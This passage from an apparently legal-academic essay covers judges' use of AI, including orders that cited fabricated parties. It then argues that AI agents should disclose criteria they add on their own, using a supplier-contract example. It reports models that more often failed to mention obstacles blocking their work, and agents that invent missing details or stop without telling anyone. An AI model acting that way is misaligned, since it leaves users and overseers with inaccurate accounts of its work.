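Fabricated material played a much larger part in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, in which teachers, students and others challenged a Mississippi law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July 2025 the federal judge Henry Wingate issued a temporary restraining order, a short-term ban on enforcing the law. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the order named eleven plaintiffs who had never been parties and quoted four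 phrases that were not in the law. The order also cited declarations by four people who did not appear in the record.

The state pointed out the errors two days later. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version, removed the original from public view and called the mistakes clerical. According to ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations, parties*, he reasoned at the time that courts may correct inadvertent errors that do not affect the substance of a ruling, and that neither side had asked him to lift or modify the order.

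He gave a fuller explanation that October, after the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee inquired. In a letter to the courts' administrative office, Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to synthesise publicly available information on the case docket. Someone then filed an early draft without the usual review. He now required a second clerk to check every draft independently, and had staff print out each cited case and attach it to the final version. The clerk had used the tool for much the same task that European courts most often give to AI, condensing material already in the case, but the result included people who had nothing to do with the case.

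Wingate later issued a preliminary injunction, which blocked the law while the case continued. On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, set the injunction aside and ordered that another judge take over the case. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) attributes the decision to the fabrications in the first order, a nonexistent case that remained in the corrected version, and misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. Two of the three judges joined the full opinion, and the third agreed only with its final paragraph, which contained the result. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional and imposed no sanction on Wingate.

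Here too the stated problem was accuracy, and neither Robinson nor Arrington reports any finding that Wingate had denied a party a hearing. A European court could still have reached the hearing question, because a judge who relies on a declaration outside the record relies on evidence that no party could answer, whether or not the person who supposedly made it exists. The defendants' lawyers needed only two days to see that the people and quotations were wrong, which suggests that they would have caught the errors if they had seen the draft.

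Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* describes an appeal judge asking whether the panel could confidently find that the made-up citations had not swayed the lower court. German courts reviewing a hearing breach likewise ask whether they can rule out that it affected the decision. A German hearing complaint returns the case to the judges who made the mistake, but the Fifth Circuit used a rarely invoked power to send the case to a different judge. Reassignment makes sense where a judge has defended the errors as clerical, but it would be excessive where a court had merely overlooked one new point in a tool's summary.

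The same month that Wingate wrote his letter, another federal judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, also admitted that his staff had used generative AI for a faulty ruling, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. His opinion of 30 June 2025 attributed statements to the defendants that did not appear in the sources it cited. A letter to Neals from Grassley, the committee's chairman, shows that the defendants' lawyers reported this three weeks later and that Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. The defendants were best able to check what they had said, but they first saw the quotations in the ruling.

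More capable tools will make fewer of these errors, but judges will still need to hear the parties, because a correct new point can surprise a party as easily as a false one.

### Every influence, or only the basis of the decision

Judges see much more AI output than they use, and views differ on how much of it they should disclose. On the strict view, the parties must see any output that may influence the decision. On the narrower view, they need to see only output that becomes a basis of the decision, and have no more right to the rest than to a list of the books the judge has read.

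The two views can lead to different results. For example, a tool trained on earlier awards might estimate the investor's lost chance at 35 per cent. The judge sees this figure, studies the exhibits and settles on 40 per cent. The judgment cites only the exhibits, so on the narrower view the judge has nothing to disclose. On the strict view, the parties should have seen the tool's estimate, because without it the judge might have settled on 60 per cent. None of the respondents to the CEPEJ's survey reported using generative AI to make numerical estimates of case outcomes, so this example is hypothetical for the courts they described.

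The strict view fits the usual wording of the adversarial principle, which covers everything that *may influence* the decision. Psychology also supports it, because judges may be unable to tell what has influenced them, like the American magistrate judges whose estimates followed the ending they had been given. In a joint paper with other court presidents, the presidents of Germany's highest regional courts (Präsidentinnen und Präsidenten der Oberlandesgerichte, 2026) warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestions too readily. If heard, the investor could at least point out that the earlier awards concerned professional traders.

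Some of the CEPEJ's wording supports this view. The guidelines call for all parties to have equal access to AI-generated results, and they give parties a right to know which elements of a judicial decision had AI assistance. But equal access could mean only that a court may not show a result to just one side. A court could also satisfy the right to know in the judgment itself, when it is too late for the parties to reply. Even then, the investor would learn nothing about the 35 per cent from a sentence stating that software helped with paragraph 12.

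Supporters of the narrower view can reply that judges have always tested ideas in private, by reading commentaries, talking to colleagues and receiving notes from clerks. The parties are entitled to discuss the resulting ground, but not how the judge reached it. Using an AI tool to find the best objections to a draft judgment is useful. If the judge had to send those objections to both sides, the parties' lawyers would charge for answering arguments the judge had already rejected, and the judge might stop looking for objections.

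The secrecy of deliberations is a further reason. It lets judges try out views and abandon them without having to defend each one, and on a panel it protects individual judges from pressure over how they argued or voted. If the parties could obtain early drafts, they would quote the court's abandoned views to attack its judgment and demand to know why the judge had departed from the AI tool's proposal. The CEPEJ says judges must not have to justify such departures, and the German court presidents regard any added pressure to do so, including from litigants, as a threat to judicial independence.

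Secrecy, however, protects the judges' discussion, not the material they discuss. Mentioning the archive documents in *Krčmář* first in deliberations would not have entitled the court to withhold them from the parties, and the same should apply to a report found by software. A judge who has pasted a draft into a public chatbot also has a weak claim to secrecy, because the judge has already shared the text with a private company. The CEPEJ advises courts against free commercial tools partly because the provider may use such data to train its models.

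The narrower view is more convincing for legal theories and discarded drafts. The parties lose little if they never hear of an idea the judge rejected, and they will receive notice of any idea the judge keeps. The view works badly for an estimate derived from data the parties cannot examine. Such an estimate resembles an expert's opinion, and a judge who wants to consult one should show it to the parties or not look at it. The view also works badly for a summary that the judge reads instead of the pleadings, because the judge then considers only what the summary includes.

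Either view works only if someone can find out what the judge saw. The Hessian court's use of ChatGPT became known only because nobody had deleted the tags from five links. The CEPEJ wants courts to document clearly any use of generative AI in judicial decision-making. A court could open this record only to a reviewing court. That would keep deliberations from the parties but let another judge check whether an undisclosed source had shaped the result. Reviewing judges would have more to read, though, and the record still would not prove which entries had affected the decision.

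The German court presidents focus on who makes the decision. Their paper treats AI support as generally compatible with Article 103(1) if the judge conducts the proceedings, above all the oral hearing, and alone has the final say. They rule out full automation and would let judges adopt a system's suggestion only after examining it and forming their own conviction. These conditions are necessary but do not prevent a surprise decision, since the judges in *Krčmář* met all of them and still breached Article 6.

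### Letting the parties check the summary

Germany's state justice ministers have proposed a hearing for one specific kind of AI output. At their meeting in Hamburg on 11 and 12 June 2026, they adopted Bavaria's resolution *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (Justizministerkonferenz, 2026). It approves of AI that organises files and sets the parties' submissions side by side, especially in mass litigation, but only to prepare a decision. Judges must still decide the case and make the binding findings of fact themselves.

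In suitable cases, a court might want to base its decision solely on a machine-made compilation of the parties' submissions. The ministers believe the parties must then be able to check the compilation and raise objections. The resolution, which is not law, asks the federal justice minister to examine this procedure as part of the coming reform of the Code of Civil Procedure.

The proposal would put the check at the right time, before the judge decides. German parties can already ask a court to correct the statement of facts in a judgment, but by then the judge has relied on those facts. An earlier check is most valuable in the mass cases the ministers have in mind. If a car buyer's pleading matches a thousand others except for one paragraph about a repair, a compilation built around the common arguments could easily omit that paragraph, and the buyer's lawyer is most likely to notice.

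The word "solely" severely limits the protection. A judge who works from the compilation but opens the original pleadings twice has not relied on it alone, even though the judge may have chosen those pages because of the compilation. The parties would also have to trust the judge's own description of the preparation. A simpler rule would give them the compilation whenever the judge uses it as the main account of their arguments. The parties would have more to read, but it would be about their own case, and it would not disclose the judge's view of the case.

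The ministers do not specify how long the parties should have to respond or what follows if they say nothing. A court might treat silence as agreement that the compilation is complete. This would make the check more useful to the court and stop a party who notices an omission from saving it for an appeal. But the buyer has already made the argument in a pleading that the court has a constitutional duty to consider. Treating silence as a waiver would shift the risk of the software's mistakes from the court, which chose to use it, to the party. This would most harm parties without a lawyer to compare forty pages of compilation with the file. It would be fairer to treat silence as accepting only how the compilation is arranged, without waiving any argument in the pleadings.

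## What the duty would ask of an AI assistant that introduces new issues

An AI assistant that raises a point of its own should tell the user if the result depends on that point, and should do so before acting if the action is hard to undo. This is an argument by analogy, since Article 16 of the French code, Article 103(1) of the German Basic Law and Article 6 of the European Convention bind courts, not assistants. The reasons behind them may still apply, because a user can also lose money or the chance to choose because of a consideration that nobody mentioned.

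Suppose a shop-fitting company needs a year's supply of shelving. Its manager gives an AI assistant three bids and asks it to rank them on price and delivery and sign with the winner. The assistant is an agent, meaning it can take actions such as sending emails and signing contracts. It looks up the bidders' accounts and adds a third criterion, solvency (a supplier's ability to pay its debts). This reverses the ranking, and the assistant is about to sign with the supplier that came last on the manager's criteria.

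### What an assistant can add

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) defines a request as underspecified when its wording and context do not settle which actions the user wants. An agent that acts on such a request has to assume what the user intends.

The assistant may interpret the request differently from how the manager meant it, for example by taking "delivery" to mean punctuality instead of speed. It may assume that the company needs the same quantity as last year. It may also bring in an outside fact, such as a bidder's accounts, or apply a criterion that the user never named.

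Users' questions often leave much for an assistant to add. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected the questions that three junior researchers put to an AI research agent over two weeks. They compared the first and last versions of 203 questions that the researchers had reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 cases, the last version contained information missing from the first. Of those 176 first versions, 45 per cent lacked limits such as a period or place, 37 per cent lacked a precise technical term, and 33 per cent lacked a preference such as a criterion for the answer. Three people are a small sample, but all were trained researchers, and other users may well leave out more.

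How much an assistant would have to disclose depends on which legal test it follows. Under the French test, it would have to disclose any addition on which the result rests. Under the German constitutional test, it would not have to disclose additions that a careful, informed user should expect. Under the Strasbourg test, it would have to disclose an addition that changes the result in a way even a diligent user could not anticipate.

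| Addition | French trigger | German constitutional trigger | Strasbourg trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Delivery" means punctuality | Disclose | Usually silent, since both readings are tenable | Disclose if it unexpectedly changes the winner |
| Same quantity as last year | Disclose | Silent, unless the company's needs have plainly changed | Usually silent |
| A bidder's accounts | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose the accounts themselves |
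| Solvency as a criterion | Disclose | Arguable | Disclose, because it reverses the order |

The manager should receive the accounts, not just a solvency score, as the heirs in *Krčmář* should have received the archive documents. She might notice that the accounts are two years old or belong to another company with a similar name.

The German test may not require the assistant to disclose the solvency issue, because experienced buyers know that suppliers go bankrupt. But the manager named two criteria and had some reason to think the assistant would keep to them. Section 139(2) of the German code would be a better model, since it depends on what the actual party has overlooked. An assistant that has worked with the manager for months may know whether she checks accounts herself, but it should disclose more to a new user.

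### Asking, stating and recording

The assistant can ask the user about a new point before continuing, or it can finish the work, state the point in its answer and invite correction. It can also record the point where the user can find it later. The choice should depend mainly on how easily the user can undo the result.

If the manager had asked only for a ranking, a sentence at the top noting the solvency issue would be enough. She would read it before signing anything and see what difference solvency makes. If the assistant signs the contract itself, she would read that sentence too late, so the assistant should ask her before signing. For small choices that anyone can reverse, such as the order of columns in a spreadsheet, the assistant need only keep a record.

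People often use the middle method without thinking. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) compares people and language models in a task where one participant tells another what to build. The human builders often carried out a step and then asked "like that?", which none of the tested models did. Questions mostly arose from gaps in the goal, such as an instruction that gave the colour and number of blocks but not their orientation, and seldom from ambiguous wording. An assistant that looks only for unclear words would therefore miss many points worth raising.

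A later record has a further weakness when the agent writes it, because the agent may leave out problems it met. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests these new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. On most other alignment tests, both models were about level with the earlier GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's summary, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

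An obstacle often leads the assistant to introduce a new issue. If the assistant cannot open one bidder's accounts and guesses a solvency score, the manager needs to know that the figure is a guess. The surrounding software's automatic log would show the failed attempt even if the assistant's report did not, much as a German court's file shows whether the judge gave notice.

### The supplier contract

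The assistant gives solvency a weight of one third and the manager's criteria the remaining two thirds.

| Supplier | Price | Price and delivery score | Solvency score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €400,000 | 84 | 30 | 66 |
| B | €405,000 | 78 | 60 | 72 |
| C | €410,000 | 72 | 90 | 78 |

The weight matters as much as the criterion. At one sixth all three suppliers would score 75, and below that A would still win. A useful question would therefore include both:

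> On price and delivery, A comes first and C last. I also considered solvency, which you did not ask for, because A's latest accounts (attached) show that it owes more than it owns. If solvency counts for a third, C comes first and A last. If it counts for less than a sixth, A stays first. C costs 10,000 euros more than A. I have not signed anything. Should solvency count, and do you know of anything that would protect us if A failed?

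Suppose A has a 15 per cent chance of failing during the contract, which would cost the company 80,000 euros. The expected loss is 12,000 euros, so it is just worth paying C 10,000 euros more if C is almost certain to survive. But if A's parent company has guaranteed to cover such losses, in an agreement only the manager knows about, choosing C wastes 10,000 euros.

If there is a 10 per cent chance of such a guarantee, signing with C without asking has an expected cost of 0.10 × 10,000 = 1,000 euros. Asking takes two minutes of the manager's time, which costs 2 euros at 60 euros an hour. Asking would be worthwhile even if the chance of a guarantee were one in 4,000.

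More generally, asking pays when

p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that the assistant's choice is wrong, r is the chance that the user's answer corrects it, L is the loss that the correction avoids, and c is the cost of asking, including delay. If the manager answers hastily and mentions the guarantee only half the time, the question is still worth 500 euros.

A right to cancel helps only if the manager learns in time that there is a reason to use it. Suppose the company can cancel free of charge within two weeks, so the assistant signs and explains the criterion in its report. If the manager reads the report in time in four cases out of five, the expected cost falls from 1,000 to 200 euros, which is still a hundred times the cost of asking the question.

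For an 80-euro order of printer paper, a 10 per cent chance of wasting 10 euros is an expected loss of 1 euro, so a two-minute question costs more than it saves. A question is also useless if every answer would lead to the same supplier, however large the contract. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) similarly describes an agent that asks only when it expects the answer both to reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and to improve its next action. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark for long tasks, measures how much performance improves per question and how agents behave when researchers change how burdensome asking seems to them.

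Waiting for the manager can cost more than it saves. Suppose all the bids lapse at five o'clock, she is on a flight until morning, and a new round of bidding would cost 3,000 euros, while waiting would save only 1,000. The assistant should first ask the suppliers for another day. If they refuse, signing with C is cheaper than waiting. But the manager authorised a choice on price and delivery, and C came last on those. If a hearing is also a matter of respect for the person affected, the assistant should not commit the company on a criterion it introduced itself unless she has given it that freedom.

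### What developers tell their models

Under the 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, a model should consider which of its steps depend on what it has assumed the user wants, and should ask the user for clarification where that is appropriate (OpenAI, 2025). An earlier version had a separate rule on stating assumptions and asking questions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by Mowshowitz, lists that rule as a guideline, the kind of rule that gives way most easily to context. The rule against lying ranks higher, but an assistant that silently adds the issue of solvency has not necessarily lied, so the weaker rule is the relevant one.

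OpenAI expects agents to work independently, and its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes agents that fill in missing details while carefully controlling side effects in the real world. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's description of one of its 2026 models, says that the model fills routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. If the user does not reply, the model proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. By that standard, the assistant should ask about solvency and should not sign until the manager answers.

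In Codex, the model can also ask a question and continue any work that does not depend on the reply. Asking therefore causes less delay than it does for a judge, who usually has to stop. The shelving assistant could prepare contracts with both A and C while the manager thinks.

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* quotes its account of honesty, which includes being transparent and forthright as well as truthful. Being forthright means volunteering what the other person would want to know, and a manager would want to know that a criterion she never mentioned had reversed her ranking.

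Anthropic mostly explains its reasons to Claude instead of giving it fixed rules, because a model can apply rules badly in situations nobody anticipated. It keeps fixed rules for some especially high-stakes behaviour, since they make a model more predictable and easier to test. French and German law differ on the same choice over which points a judge must disclose. For assistants, a mixture seems best. Judgement is good enough for most additions to an answer, but a fixed rule against signing contracts based on an undisclosed criterion would be easy to follow and check. The rule would still have to work in practice, and Anthropic warns in *Claude's constitution* that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

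### What assistants do with incomplete requests

Wen and colleagues also tested how research agents handle requests that lack important information. They took questions from three existing sets and made a second version of each by removing limits or preferences, or by replacing technical terms with vaguer words. They gave both versions to three agents, and another model scored each answer against the complete question.

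Without the limits or the technical terms, the answers usually met the original need significantly less well. Removing preferences did less harm. For the two agents whose citations the researchers could check, the cited documents supported the answers about as well as before. A user therefore can't conclude from accurate footnotes that the agent has answered the right question. The manager could check every figure in A's accounts and still not realise that solvency had decided the ranking.

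Most often the agents showed no sign of noticing that anything was missing. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and carried on. In three of the four conditions, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that had noticed nothing.

Wen and colleagues suggest that this happened because agents notice mainly the worst gaps, which hurt any answer. That is more likely than that stating the assumptions made the answers worse. The test also could not show the main benefit of a stated assumption, because no user had the chance to correct it before the scoring. But the test did show that stating an assumption is no substitute for a reply from the user.

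AI agents that carry out tasks behave similarly. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) reports tests in which agents received incomplete instructions for managing computer systems. DeepSeek-v4 asked the user a question in 1.7 per cent of runs and acted in 83 per cent. Anthropic's Haiku asked in 44.5 per cent of runs with Claude Code and 38.3 per cent with another program, OpenCode. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8 per cent of runs with its own software but only 10.5 per cent with OpenCode, where it often stopped after a trial run without asking.

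The model therefore matters most, but the software around it can suppress its questions, so a company choosing a purchasing assistant should test the whole product. It should also count how often the assistant stops without telling anyone, since a manager who receives neither a contract nor a question may discover the problem only after the bids have expired.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes one benchmark in which ten language models asked too few questions, a problem that worsened as a conversation went on, and another in which agents tended to invent missing details for their tools instead of asking. *AgentAbstain* itself pairs tasks in which an agent should act with similar ones in which it should not, so an agent cannot do well by always asking.

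### Whether constant disclosure buries what matters

A user who receives forty notices a day will stop reading them and will miss the one about solvency among those on rounding and file formats. This lowers r in the formula above. If the chance that the manager's answer corrects a mistake falls from 90 to 10 per cent, the value of the same supplier question falls from 900 to 100 euros. The French trigger works for judges partly because a court writes only a few such letters per case.

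The objection is realistic. In experiments by Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, models that were only told to ask for clarification either asked on every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. The researchers propose training models in when and how to ask at the same time. Their method rewards a question by how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, and separately rewards asking when a request is ambiguous.

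An assistant can apply a similar test to its own additions by removing each one and producing the result again. Removing solvency changes the winner from C to A, so the assistant should ask about it. If a different assumption about quantity doesn't change the ranking, the assistant only needs to note the assumption in the record. Judges can hardly decide a case repeatedly to find out which points matter, but an assistant can rank three bids again in seconds.

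This suggests using separate triggers for recording an addition, mentioning it in the answer, and interrupting the user. The assistant can record additions as broadly as the French rule does, since nobody has to read the record unless something goes wrong. In the answer, it can mention additions a careful user would not expect, and it can interrupt the user only for those that change a result the user cannot easily undo.

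An agent can sort only the additions it has noticed. A separate program could compare the reasons in the answer with the user's request, much as a reviewing court compares a judgment with the file. Wen and colleagues did something similar for search terms. They checked whether each word came from the user's question, an earlier search or a document the agent had found, and counted the words that came from none of these. The share of such words usually rose when the question was incomplete, so they suggest using it as a sign that the user has left something out.

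### Where an assistant differs from a judge

Most assistants serve one person, who chose them, can ignore their advice and can answer back at any time. If a ranking looks odd, the manager can ask why and have a new one within a minute, whereas the women from Varna had no further appeal in Bulgaria. An assistant may also take its user's side, so there is no worry, as there is with a judge, that raising a point means helping one party. And users can give up the protection, for example by telling the assistant to use its own judgement on anything under 500 euros.

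But the freedom to answer back helps users little if they don't know what to object to. It helps even less once an agent has signed a contract, because the company then owes money to a supplier who knew nothing of the manager's instructions.

The comparison is also strong when the advice concerns someone who is absent. Suppose a manager asks whether to promote an employee, and the assistant finds a news report about a fraud committed by a person of the same name. Telling the manager about the report does not protect the employee, who is the only one able to say that it concerns somebody else. The assistant should advise the manager to ask the employee about the report before relying on it. Supplier A has a similar but weaker claim to be asked, since it may have newer accounts showing that it has paid its debts.

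An AI assistant is most like a court when it helps two people settle a dispute. Two business partners might ask it to divide the money from the sale of their van according to what each paid. The assistant notices from the mileage records that one partner used the van for holidays, and deducts 1,500 euros from that partner's share. Neither partner had raised private use. If the assistant explains the deduction only to the partner who typed the last message, the other may never learn of it and so never contest it, for example by pointing to an old agreement that both could use the van for free. The assistant should show both partners the records and the proposed deduction. If they have agreed in advance to accept its figure, it should not give one until both have had a chance to reply.
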